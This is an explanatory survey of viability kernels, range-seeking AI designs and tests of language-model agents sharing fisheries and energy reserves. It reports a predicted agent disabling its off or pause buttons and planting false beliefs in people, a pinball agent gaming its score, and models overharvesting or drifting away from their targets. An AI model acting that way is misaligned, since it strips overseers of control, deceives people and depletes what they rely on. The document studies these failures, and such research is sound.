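Suppose the only limit is a minimum stock of 10, and a manager can cut the catch or close the fishery. If the unregulated fleet would take 8 units, stocks above 20 are a shelter. Stocks from 10 to 20 are a glade, since closing the fishery for a year or two brings them above 20. If the fleet would take 13 units, there is no shelter. The manager can still keep any stock above 10, so the kernel is the same, but all of it is now a backwater. If the managing agency lost its funding, stocks above 20 in the first fishery would stay within the limit, but any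 stock in the second would eventually fall below 10.

States outside the kernel differ in how often the system can return from them to acceptable states. In an "eddy" it can return again and again but can't stay. In an "abyss" it can return only a limited number of times, and in a "trench" it can't return at all.

In a "lake", the manager must choose between keeping the system acceptable by managing it for ever and accepting a bad period in exchange for safety afterwards. Heitzig and colleagues argue that people should face such choices before any optimisation begins, because the choices concern which kinds of risk to live with. Their framework doesn't settle the choice, and an optimiser with weights for each kind of harm would make it without anyone noticing.

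*Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) gives a way to compute these regions. The removal algorithm leaves only the shelter when it is run with the default dynamics alone, and the whole kernel when it is run with every management option. Similar calculations find the states from which the system can reach a shelter.

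They tested this on a small model of the climate and the world economy. The model tracks the extra carbon in the atmosphere, economic output, and accumulated experience with renewable energy. Extra carbon must stay at or below 345 billion tonnes, and output must stay at or above $40 trillion a year. Managers can slow economic growth, make renewables cheaper relative to fossil fuels, or both.

Where there is enough experience with renewables, they displace fossil fuels without help, and the system is in a shelter. In the backwater, the modelled economy runs on fossil fuels, and climate damage eventually stops its growth. With a basic growth rate of 3%, growth stops at 350 billion tonnes of carbon, just over the limit. With 1.5%, it stops at 175 billion tonnes, but output is only $24 trillion, which is below the minimum. A rate of 2.7% satisfies both limits, with 315 billion tonnes and about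 $44 trillion, but managers have to hold growth down for ever. If they couldn't hold the basic rate below about 2.95%, this backwater would disappear.

Kittel and colleagues placed the world of the mid-2010s in a "lake", where it had two options. It could exceed the carbon limit for a time and reach the shelter, or stay within both limits by restraining growth permanently. Waiting too long would remove the choice. The model is too crude to support this as a claim about the real world. For example, they found no reliable figure for how quickly experience with renewables fades, so they guessed 50 years. The model is useful for showing that a system can be within its limits today and have no route to safety that stays within them.

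### How the computing cost grows

Most models have no formula for the kernel, so a computer has to find it by dividing the possible states into a grid. The standard method, which the mathematician Patrick Saint-Pierre published in 1994, applies the removal algorithm to the grid points. It tends to include some states that are outside the kernel. A simple version for the fishery, in which the computer rounds every stock to a whole number, shows why. A stock of 19 falls to 18.7, rounds back to 19, and seems able to last for ever, but it actually drops below 10 in the ninth year.

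A finer grid reduces the error, but the number of points multiplies with each new variable. With 1,000 points for each variable, two variables need a million points and four need a trillion. Alvarez and colleagues' first calculation for Lake Bourget, with two variables, took about 16 minutes on a laptop processor. Martin mentions that a fuller model would add phosphorus in the mud and in the soil. At the same speed per point, a calculation with all four variables would take about 30 years. Allowing for uncertainty about m also lengthened one calculation from 21 minutes to almost two hours. Kittel and colleagues describe a method that uses machine learning to draw the kernel's boundary from fewer points. Such methods and better hardware help, but a real forest or city has far more than four variables that matter.

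One way to reduce the work is to ask a narrower question. Gajardo and colleagues start from the system's present state and look for all the limits that it could respect from now on. The answer has one dimension for each limit, however many variables the system has, so it is easier to compute when there are many variables and few limits. With 80 units of fish in the water, for example, the fishery could promise any of these:

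| Minimum stock | Largest catch it can promise every year |
|---|---|
| 80 | 8 |
| 70 | 10.5 |
| 60 | 12 |
| 50 | 12.5 |

This is also closer to the decision people face, since they have to take today's stock as given and choose what to demand of it. The table shows that the last half unit of catch would mean 10 fewer units of fish in the water.

### When biodiversity responds slowly

A kernel is only as accurate as the dynamics used to compute it, and leaving out a link between variables can make it too large. In *Impacts of biodiversity-dependent ecosystem service debts on the safe operating space*, Eppinga, Pérez-Cárdenas and colleagues (2025) studied one such link in a model of people who live off a forest. In the basic version, the number of people the land can support is proportional to the number of trees. In the extended version, the trees provide habitat for other species, and those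 species provide the services that people depend on.

The extra link makes the warning signs fainter. With their parameters, a full forest supports about 625 people per square kilometre, half a forest 614, and a tenth of a forest 538. The basic version, without the link, gives 700, 350 and 70. This is because a modest area of habitat holds most of the species, and a modest number of species provides most of the services. Species also disappear slowly after the trees go, with half of the eventual losses taking 50 years. People therefore go on cutting almost as much wood, so their demand, like the fishery's required catch, barely falls as the resource shrinks.

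Adding the link created a tipping point that the basic version lacks. Eppinga and colleagues define the safe operating space as the combinations of tree growth and harvesting for which a stable balance between people and forest exists. The link shrank this space and reduced the number of starting points from which the system reached the balance. These results held when they changed the formulas and varied the parameters.

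This isn't a viability kernel, because the model has no manager who could reduce the harvest. The model also leaves out trade with other regions and hasn't been tested against a real forest. A steward who noticed the decline early might do better than the people in the model, but the decline could be hard to notice. In some simulations, the population, the forest and its species barely changed for a long time and then collapsed, with no recent shock to explain it. In others, a forest that had lost many trees began to recover but later collapsed.

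Eppinga and colleagues conclude that recent stability can't show that a system is safe. This is true even in the simple fishery, where a stock of 19.9 with a catch of 8 loses less than 0.3 units in its first five years but falls below 10 in the eighteenth year.

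## Designing an agent that aims at a range instead of a maximum

A viability kernel shows which states are safe, but finding one takes an accurate model and, beyond a few variables, an impractical amount of computing. Some AI researchers instead change what they tell an agent to aim for. A homeostatic agent tries to hold several variables near set values. An aspiration-based agent tries to get expected results within a chosen range. A quantilizer picks at random from the better examples of ordinary behaviour. Other agents are penalised for destroying options, either their own or people's.

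### Homeostatic agents

Ashby called variables such as body temperature and blood sugar essential, because an animal dies if they move too far outside their normal range. In 1948 he built a machine called the homeostat to show that a simple mechanism could keep such variables within limits. Each of its four units had a pivoted magnet, and the position of each magnet affected the currents that moved the others. When a magnet swung too far, a switch in that unit jumped at random to another of its 25 settings, which changed how the unit responded to the others. The switches kept jumping until they reached a combination that kept all four magnets near the centre.

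The homeostat would be poor at managing a complex system. It reacts only once a variable is out of bounds, which may be too late for a lake near a tipping point. Its random search also becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. If each of 20 variables independently has an even chance of ending up within its limits after a random change, all 20 will end up there about once in a million tries.

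Animals learn from experience and act in advance. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, explain how with a formula for "drive", the animal's overall distance from its ideal state:

D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current level of a variable such as water or glucose, and hᵢ* is its set point. The reward for an action is how much it reduces D.

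Suppose n is 4, m is 2, and an animal is 4 units short of water. The first unit it drinks lowers the drive from 16 to 9, for a reward of 7. The fourth gives a reward of only 1, and a fifth would overshoot and give −1. If the animal is also 5 units short of food, the first unit of water gives only about 3.1, while a unit of food gives about 7.1. The animal therefore turns to its most pressing need. This fits experiments in which hunger suppresses other motives.

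The rule also rewards preparation. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, animals received alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive signal. Over eight days, the alcohol lowered their temperature less and less. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to compensate in advance. A steward also needs to be able to act in advance, cutting phosphorus before the water turns green.

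Keramati and Gutkin prove that collecting this reward and staying near the set points are the same task, as long as the agent discounts the future. With yearly steps, the total discounted reward works out as

D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, the drive at the start, so it does best by keeping all later drives low. Without discounting, the rewards along the way cancel out and only the starting and final drives matter. The agent would earn 4 for a lake whose drive drops straight from 4 to 0, and also for one whose drive rises from 4 to 10, stays there for two more years and then drops to 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would still earn 4 for the first lake but only about 1.3 for the second. A designer who doesn't want to use discounting could instead penalise the drive itself every year.

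### Why the penalty has to get steeper

A homeostatic agent with several variables needs a way to combine them, and simple addition works badly. Suppose a lake steward has two affordable plans, which leave three variables at these distances from their targets:

| | Clarity | Water level | Fish | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| Plan B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 34 |

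An agent that adds up the distances picks plan A and gives up on the fish. Each unit of deviation adds the same penalty whichever variable it belongs to, so the agent neglects the variable that is hardest to fix. If the agent squares the distances before adding them, a unit adds more to the penalty when the deviation is already large. Going from 8 to 9 adds 17, while going from 3 to 4 adds only 7, so the agent picks plan B.

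Squaring the errors discourages an agent from sacrificing one variable for the others, but doesn't rule it out. With 100 variables, leaving one of them 9 units off gives a penalty of 81, while leaving all of them 1 unit off gives a penalty of 100. The penalties also depend on the units of measurement. Recording clarity in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its squared penalty by 10,000, so someone has to choose a scale for each variable, and that choice determines how much error in one variable the agent will accept to reduce error in another.

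There is still a good case for giving an agent many target ranges at once. An AI with the single goal of keeping 100 paper clips in a bin might build ever thicker walls around the bin to make sure the number stays at 100. If it also has targets for spending, energy use and noise, building the walls soon pushes those out of range. Once every variable is near its target, the agent has little to gain from doing anything more. This protection works only if someone has included a variable that the walls would disturb.

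A badly chosen target can make a steep penalty harmful. Suppose the lake could never support the target for fish, and the stock is 20 units short of it. Closing the gap by one unit reduces the penalty by 39 points. The agent would let clarity drift 6 units from its target to achieve that, because the drift adds only 36 points.

A range gives an agent more leeway than a set point, because movement inside the range carries no penalty. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, reviews designs in which an AI monitors its own condition, such as its energy supply or the strain on its motors. In the general formula, each variable has a preferred range. The agent adds up weighted penalties for leaving those ranges, multiplies the sum by a number λ and subtracts the result from its task reward. Candia-Rivera suggests that this may prevent success at the task from making up for serious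 internal instability. That holds only if the task reward has a ceiling or λ is large enough. With λ at 1 and squared penalties, a variable 9 units out of range adds a penalty of 81, which a task reward of 100 would still outweigh. These variables also describe the agent's own health, whereas an agent looking after a lake would need variables that describe the lake's health.

A homeostatic agent must also judge its needs correctly. Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals use taste to estimate what food or water will do for them, and that this explains why they seek saccharin, which has no calories. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that gave them water by mouth, but did not learn to peck one that sent the same amount straight to the stomach. A steward that judges a lake by a sensor near the inlet could make a similar mistake.

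Learning by trial and error is also dangerous when mistakes can't be reversed. In one simulation, an agent that knew nothing about its environment started 30 units from its set point and never strayed more than about 40 units from it in a million steps. It succeeded because it moved one unit at a time and could always step back, but a manager can't step back once a lake has passed a tipping point.

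### Aspiration-based agents

Squared penalties discourage extremes, but the agent still works with one combined score. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, keep the measures separate. The user names several measures that add up over time, such as water released and money spent, and specifies an aspiration set, which contains the acceptable combinations of expected totals. The set can allow trade-offs. In their example, a shopper wants ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.

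The algorithm first works backwards from the end to find the feasible set, which contains every expected total that some policy could achieve. The agent can succeed if this set overlaps with the aspiration set. It then acts one step at a time, and after each step it works out what to aim for next.

For example, an agent might control a reservoir that feeds a wetland over two seasons, with an aspiration of 9 to 11 units of water in total. In the second season it can release anything from 2 to 8 units. In the first it considers opening the gate halfway, which is equally likely to deliver 3 units (if the season is dry) or 7 (if it is wet). The average is 5, so the expected total could be anything from 7 to 13. The middle of the aspiration, 10, is halfway along that range. The agent therefore aims halfway along the second season's range too, at 5 units, and keeps the same width, so its new aspiration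 is 4 to 6.

If the agent releases 5 units in the second season, the wetland receives 8 in total after a dry start and 12 after a wet one. The average is the promised 10, but neither total is within 9 to 11. The general method would also let the agent aim for 7 units after a dry season and 3 after a wet one, which always brings the total to 10. The guarantee holds for both choices because it covers only the expected total.

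The agent's own choices can add to the spread of outcomes. Dima and colleagues let it pick one action freely, by any criterion or at random, and then mix in others to bring the average back into the aspiration set. Suppose the possible water releases are 0, 50 and 100 units, and the aspiration is an average of 40 to 60. If the agent picks keeping the gate shut and the action mixed in is opening it fully, the algorithm shuts the gate with the highest probability that keeps the average in range, which is 60%. The result is a drought 60% of the time and a flood 40% of the time, with an acceptable average of 40.

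Dima and colleagues discuss preferring actions that lead to a small variance, but only as an optional extra. A stronger remedy is to use the events themselves as the measures. The user can require that the chances of drought and flood each be at most 5%, and the guarantee then limits exactly those chances. Each state has to include whether a flood or drought has already happened, which makes the model larger. The user also has to know in advance which events to list.

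With several measures, the feasible set becomes a shape with many corners. The algorithm replaces it with a simpler shape, a triangle for two measures or a tetrahedron for three. The corners of the simpler shape are the results of a few reference policies. If the next aspiration doesn't fit inside this shape, the algorithm shrinks the aspiration until it fits.

Preparing for a task takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions (combinations of a state, an action and a next state). Numerical experiments support Dima and colleagues' conjecture that the number of reference policies the computer must try grows only in proportion to the number of measures. The work at each step grows at most with the fourth power of the number of measures, so going from three to six could multiply it by 16. This is efficient for a guarantee of this kind, but as in viability theory, the number of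 states still multiplies with each new variable. The method also assumes a correct model with known probabilities.

An agent that aims at a range still has choices to make, and Dima and colleagues suggest that it make them with safety in mind. It might prefer actions close to what people usually do, and avoid states from which it could throw the whole system into disorder if it malfunctioned. They advise against minimising any of these risks outright, and prefer that the agent favour safer actions while keeping some randomness.

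### When the target is out of reach

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for stopping at an option that is good enough. A satisficer needs a threshold, and an agent that is still learning may not know whether any option can meet it. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026) study a simple rule for this situation in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*. For each option, the agent subtracts the threshold from the average result and multiplies the difference by the option's share of past trials. It then picks the option with the highest value.

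The agent settles on an option that meets the threshold, but if none does, it favours options it has rarely tried. Suppose the threshold is 1, and one option averages 0.8 over 60% of the trials while another averages 0.3 over 10%. Multiplying each option's share of the trials by its average minus the threshold gives −0.12 and −0.07, so the agent picks the second option, which is worse. In simulations with eight options and an unattainable threshold, the agent never stopped exploring and its losses kept growing. Lowering the threshold in response to evidence reduced the losses. If the threshold lies between the best and second-best options, satisficing is the same as maximising, because only the best option meets it.

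Lowering a target in response to evidence is sensible for an agent choosing between slot machines, but risky for one looking after a complex system. A lake that is slowly getting worse keeps producing evidence that the old target was too high. The agent therefore needs some limits that it can't lower.

In *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) build such limits into a small commercial model that approves or rejects actions by software agents. They start from the economist Reinhard Selten's theory of aspiration adaptation, in which a decision-maker raises one goal at a time when things go well and lowers one when no option is good enough. They add floors that no goal may fall below. If every option breaks a floor, the model rejects them all. It did this in all 80 such test cases, but in another set of cases it rejected every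 option about 29% of the time when it should have picked a safe one. Rejecting every option suits a program that guards a database better than one that manages a lake, because phosphorus keeps flowing into the lake while the program does nothing.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how far an agent can depart from ordinary behaviour. Jessica Taylor devised it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the user supplies a collection of actions, weighted, for example, by how likely a person would be to take them. The agent ranks the actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction, q.

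Suppose a fisheries department has 1,000 plans, and experienced managers are equally likely to adopt any of them. One appears to offer the biggest catch but would destroy the stock, costing $500 million.

| How the agent chooses | Chance of the ruinous plan | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Like an ordinary manager | 1 in 1,000 | $0.5 million |
| At random from the top 10% | 1 in 100 | $5 million |
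| At random from the top 1% | 1 in 10 | $50 million |
| Always the top plan | Certain | $500 million |

Picking from the top fraction q makes any one action at most 1/q times as likely as it is under ordinary behaviour, so the expected harm is also at most 1/q times as large. This limit holds even if nobody knows which plan is ruinous, or that one exists. Taylor also proves that no other rule does better while guaranteeing the same limit for every possible hidden harm.

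The bound limits hidden harm, but it can fail when plans also have hidden benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when the guarantee holds. Suppose half of the managers' plans have an unmeasured benefit of 10 for seabirds and the other half an unmeasured cost of 10. On average, ordinary management leaves the birds no worse off. But if the harmful half also brings in the bigger catches, an agent that picks from the top 50% by catch will choose a harmful plan every time. Carey proves that when hidden effects can be good or bad without limit, only plain imitation of the managers has any guarantee.

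Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments. In one, a pinball game, an agent that maximised its score trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. The quantilizers did better than the maximiser on the true goal in all three environments. They did worse than plain imitation in two of them but clearly better in the third, where a simulated robot had to hop forward and the quantilizer copied the top 1% of demonstrations. The theory gave a guarantee only for the pinball game, not for the hopping task, where the quantilizers did best. Carey notes that a real program has only a sample of people's behaviour and copies it imperfectly.

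Repeated decisions cause more trouble. Suppose farmers around a lake use fertiliser heavily in one year out of ten, at random, and the lake turns murky after five heavy years in a row. The chance that any given five years are all heavy is 1 in 100,000. If heavy use is the most profitable choice, an agent that picks each year from the most profitable 10% of the farmers' usual choices will choose it every time, and the lake will turn murky in the fifth year. The agent makes heavy use only ten times as likely in any one year, but it makes five heavy years in a row 100,000 times as likely.

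Applying the rule once, to whole five-year plans, would keep the chance at or below 1 in 10,000. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version of the rule for choosing a policy over many steps, and an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The algorithm is practical for small models, but not for a model of a lake with hundreds of variables.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises further objections. It is unclear where a trustworthy collection of actions would come from. Users will be tempted to keep lowering q, because doing so will seem to improve results until it causes a failure, possibly without warning. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to ensure that the agents it builds are quantilizers. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will rarely hand its decisions to a maximiser if people rarely do so, but this helps only while delegating decisions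 to powerful software remains unusual.

The question about the collection of actions matters most for stewardship. In the 1850s, planting spruce was ordinary behaviour for a German forester, and picking from the most profitable tenth of foresters' plans would have produced more spruce. The bound only limits expected harm to 1/q times that of current practice, so it offers little protection where current practice is already harmful.

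A rough version is easy to build. If a language model proposes ten ordinary plans and the agent takes the best, no plan is more than ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be if the model proposed only one. Training an AI to follow the rule by itself is harder, and a reply to a reader's comment on a Forethought newsletter calls it an open problem.

### Penalties for destroying options

Someone who doesn't know what people will want from a river can still try to leave them the choice. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues proposed a way to measure lost options, called relative reachability. The agent calculates how easily it could reach each possible state of the world after an action and compares that with a baseline, such as doing nothing. It then receives a penalty for the average loss of reachability.

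Suppose a valley has four possible uses: a free-flowing river, a wetland, a reservoir and farmland. Before anyone acts, all four are within reach and score 1. A permanent dam puts the river and the wetland out of reach, so their scores fall to 0 and the average loss is 0.5. If engineers could remove the dam and restore either one in ten years, and the agent discounts at 0.95 a year, those two scores would fall only to about 0.6 and the average loss would be about 0.2. The penalty therefore discourages permanent changes most.

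Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues in 2020, uses a list of extra goals instead of states. It penalises the agent for any gain or loss in its ability to pursue those goals. If the dam raised the agent's ability to generate electricity from 2 to 8 and cut its ability to maintain a salmon run from 7 to 1, each change would add 6 to the penalty. Penalising gains discourages the agent from collecting power it doesn't need for its task.

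Neither penalty gives the agent a reason to look after anything. If the lake among farms will turn murky when the agent does nothing, the baseline already includes the murky lake, so the agent is not penalised for standing by. Relative reachability also treats every state as equally worth keeping. A treatment plant that made it impossible for the lake to turn green again would remove a reachable state, so the agent would be penalised for building it. These penalties suit an agent with some other task, such as running the dam, better than one meant to keep the river healthy.

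*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) also criticises both penalties for tracking what the agent could still do but not what people could. For example, a dam controlled by the agent might leave all of the agent's options open while closing off those of everyone downstream.

### Protecting people's power

As an alternative, Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an agent that tries to keep people able to achieve a wide variety of goals. They start with a list of goals a person might have, without guessing which ones the person does have. For each goal, the agent estimates the probability that the person would achieve it if they tried. It squares these probabilities, which favours reliable options, and adds them up to get an effective number of options, X. A farmer who can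 choose between two certain outcomes has an X of 2. If the farmer can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes at 50% each, X is 1.

To combine people, the agent adds up 1/X for everyone and tries to keep the total low, now and in future. Suppose two farmers have two options each, so the total is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the agent leaves one farmer with a single option, that farmer alone contributes 1. The total then stays above 1 however many options the other farmer gains, so the trade is never worthwhile. Heitzig and Potham chose the formula partly to protect a person's last choice.

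The protection weakens as more people are involved. With three farmers who have two options each, the total is 1.5. Taking one farmer's choice away and giving the other two five options each lowers it to 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4, which the agent prefers. The 2026 paper replaces 1/X with 1/X^ξ, where ξ measures aversion to inequality. It proves that the agent won't take away one person's last choice between two options to give more options to k others who also start with two, if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. When ξ is 1, that limit is one other person. Protecting each resident of a city of a million would take a ξ of about 20, and the agent would then give almost no weight to anyone except the people with the fewest options.

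Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small grid world where a locked door blocked a simulated person's way. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside. The idea can therefore produce helpful behaviour in a simple case with one person. From a mathematical analysis of other toy cases, they also predict some desirable behaviour, such as asking for confirmation before acting on an order and not offering people more choices than they can handle.

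Heitzig and Potham also predict unwelcome behaviour. The agent would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed. It might also disable a pause button if it thought itself useful enough, or give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs led them to cooperate. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such behaviour is undesirable, because the agent would act this way only when doing so increased people's power by Heitzig and Potham's measure. That defence depends on the measure being right, and elsewhere they expect it to miss important aspects of power. They therefore have the agent favour high-scoring actions without always taking the highest-scoring one.

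A clear lake scores higher on this measure only because people can still choose between clear and murky water, while a murky lake may stay murky whatever they do. The agent would therefore guard against tipping points without being told to, which the other designs do only if somebody lists the right variable. But if people could clean and pollute the lake equally easily, the agent would have no reason to prefer either condition.

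### What each design needs from its user

| Design | What the user has to supply | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Homeostatic agent | Variables, a target or range for each, their scales, and how steeply the penalty rises | A target that the system can't reach |
| Aspiration-based agent | Measures, acceptable expected totals, and a full model of the system | An average that hides extremes |
| Quantilizer | A score, a collection of ordinary actions, and the fraction q | Ordinary actions that already do harm |
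| Option penalty | A task, a baseline, the states or goals to keep within reach, and a weight | A baseline in which the system is already declining |
| Protection of human power | Possible goals, a model of the world and of how people behave, and seven numerical settings | A model that overestimates what people can do |

The homeostatic agent's targets are probably the easiest of these for the public to debate. People can say when the lake is too green even if they can't say what fraction q should be or how averse to inequality an agent should be. The scales and the steepness of the penalty are harder to discuss, but they determine what happens when the targets conflict. An aspiration set makes such conflicts more visible, because the algorithm can show that no policy meets all the demands at once. A quantilizer requires the least understanding of the lake, because it uses the managers' experience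 in place of a model.

An agent could combine these designs by taking a collection of plans from experienced managers, discarding every plan whose predicted chance of a green lake or a bankrupt farm is too high, and picking at random from the rest. The quantilizer's bound still holds, because it depends only on the share of ordinary plans that remain. If a fifth of the plans pass, no plan becomes more than five times as likely as before. If only one in a thousand passes, the factor is a thousand, so the protection from relying on ordinary practice weakens as fewer ordinary plans meet the limits.

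## How AI systems behave when told to keep a balance

The designs in the previous section build restraint into an agent's mathematics. Many of today's AI agents are language models that take instructions in words, so it would be much easier to tell one to keep several things in balance. Since 2024, researchers have tested how these agents behave in simulations of fisheries, energy reserves, shared budgets and towns.

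An agent may fail such a test because it misreads the instruction or misjudges how the system works, which a clearer prompt or a better model could fix. It may understand the task but lose track of it during a long run. Or its training may have left it with a habit of raising scores, even when the task calls for stopping. That habit would be the most worrying cause, because a more capable model could still have it despite understanding the task perfectly.

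### Keeping one or two levels in range

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, mostly in early 2025. Each model played four simple 100-step games, ten times each. At every step, the model received the current state, a separate reward for each objective, and the full record of its earlier choices. It answered with one or two whole numbers.

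In one game the model had to keep a single level near a target. Random changes moved the level up or down, and the model could add to it but not subtract, so it had to wait whenever the level was too high. If the level was more than 10 units off target, the model lost 10 points for every unit. Both models mostly succeeded.

Another game had two independent levels, each with a target of 100. Both models sometimes pushed one level far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini handled both levels well for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second whether or not it was low, and that level finished 227 units too high. In another run, its additions to the second level grew by 5 at a time, with a few interruptions, until it was adding 325 units in a single step. That level ended almost 11,000 units above its target.

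In a third game, the model divided up to 10 units a step between two stores. Each extra unit in a store was worth less than the last, and the model was penalised for letting the stores get out of balance. In one run, the prompt said that balancing the stores was beneficial. GPT-4o mini began with a split of 5 and 5, then chose 4 and 6, 3 and 7, 2 and 8, 1 and 9, and finally 0 and 10, where it stayed until the end.

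In the last game, the models harvested potatoes from a field that regrows faster when more are left. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too many and GPT-4o mini took too few. In one run, GPT-4o mini was still cycling through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 when the field was full, although by the game's growth formula it could have taken 5 at every step and kept the field full.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no failure rates. They publish extracts from runs that went wrong, but some runs went well throughout. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and there seems to be no published rerun on newer ones.

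### What could explain the drift

Misreading the task can't be the whole explanation. Both models could hold one level in range, and GPT-4o mini held two for 40 steps. Even in the run that reached 11,000, it was still correcting the first level. Just before the last step, that level was 6 units too low, and the model added exactly 6. The record of earlier steps was also well within the length of text the models could handle, so they hadn't run out of space for it.

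A habit of raising scores explains the behaviour better, but not perfectly. The prompt told the models to "optimise for the best rewards", and each unit they added earned a point. But when GPT-4o mini added 315 units in one step, it earned 315 points and lost more than 100,000 in penalties. In the game with two stores, its last step earned about 0.9 points for the harvest and lost 489 for the imbalance. The model was clearly not maximising its total score, and was at most raising one reward while ignoring the others.

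The regular steps of 5 suggest that the model was continuing a pattern rather than trying to consume as much as possible. Language models tend to continue patterns in the text they are given, which here included a growing list of the model's own answers. Copying the trend in those answers would produce requests of 15, 20, 25 and 30. Because the supply was unlimited, an agent trying to maximise its consumption could have asked for a million units at once. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) cites some support from a 2025 study by Arike and colleagues, in which models drifted from their goals while trading simulated shares. Matching earlier patterns seemed to be the main cause there too.

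Pihlakas and Kuriakose list this kind of self-imitation as one of four hypotheses. The others are that models default to maximising when uncertain, that training on a simple sum of rewards leads them to neglect some objectives, and that long, repetitive runs disturb their internal state. They tested none of these in the games, although they cite a 2025 study by Shen and colleagues as confirming a version of the last. The only remedy they tried was the hint about balancing, which improved results but did not end the failures.

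Two simple experiments would help identify the cause of the drift. The games don't require memory, so a researcher could hide the model's earlier answers and see whether the drift stops. If it did, self-imitation would be the likely cause. The researcher could also show the levels without any rewards, which Pihlakas and Kuriakose raise as an open question. If the drift stopped then, a habit of raising scores would be the more likely cause.

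### Sharing a fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known test of whether language models can share a resource. Its three settings are a fishery, a pasture and a polluted river. In the fishery, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what the others took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tonnes. The group can therefore take 50 tonnes a month from a full lake for ever, but the stock collapses if it falls below 5 tonnes.

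Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, with five runs in each setting. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full twelve months in 53% of runs. Most of the others never did, and several destroyed the resource in the first month every time. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. Adding a selfish newcomer to a group of GPT-4o agents cut the resource's survival rate to 33%.

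Piatti and colleagues mainly blame the collapses on poor foresight, because most models failed to work out what their catches would do to the stock. Groups lasted much longer when each agent was prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as it did. But the prompt, as quoted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), also includes how much the agents can take before the stock shrinks, so some of the improvement may have come from having the arithmetic done for them rather than from moral reasoning.

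Newer models at first appear to do much better. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, ran a similar game with four agents and twelve rounds. The table shows the share of five runs in which the resource lasted to the end. The "boss" and the "king" both choose after seeing what everyone else took. The boss has the same limit as the others, while the king can take everything that is left.

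| Model | All equal | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Better models can't fully explain the scores in the first column, because GPT-4o scores 100% in Borah's game but only 53% in GovSim. Borah's game is easier because an agent has little temptation to take more. Each extra unit earns it 1 point but reduces its share of what remains by three quarters of a point. In GovSim, an agent's reward is just its catch.

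The last column matters more for stewardship, since a steward may well have more power than anyone else who uses the system. GPT-5 shared well among equals, but with a king the resource lasted fewer than four rounds on average. A king differs from a steward, though, because it profits from what it takes. Surviving twelve rounds can also make a model look more restrained than it is. In the successful runs that Borah illustrates, GPT-4o and o3 kings took little until the final round and then took a large share.

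### When there isn't enough

AI systems find it harder to keep a balance when resources are scarce than when they are tempted to take too much. *Draining the Energy Commons* reports 180 runs from 2026 in which four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) shared an energy reserve for 24 rounds. Each agent's prompt included an instruction to keep its own electricity supply going and a warning that heavy use could reduce the group's future capacity. The agents couldn't communicate.

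Together the agents needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round from the reserve. When the reserve could replace at least that much each round, all three models kept it healthy. When it could replace only 9.2, the agents needed to save about 1.8 a round, less than 5% of their total night-time demand. They didn't save enough, and in 29 of 30 runs they emptied the reserve or came close.

Selfishness alone doesn't explain this. By the study's calculations, selfish agents with a discount factor of 0.95 per round would have preserved the reserve, while those with a factor of 0.9 would have drained it, much as the models did. Self-imitation is also an unlikely cause, because the agents saw only the present state and had no record of their earlier choices. The remaining explanations are limited planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve refills, and failure to coordinate, which the study couldn't separate.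 More reasoning cut Gemini's average shortfall below the half-full level from 46% to 10%, but didn't help the other two models.

Sometimes no plan can satisfy every limit. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave five agents a fishery and let them write laws as short computer programs, vote on them and live under them. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with five runs each.

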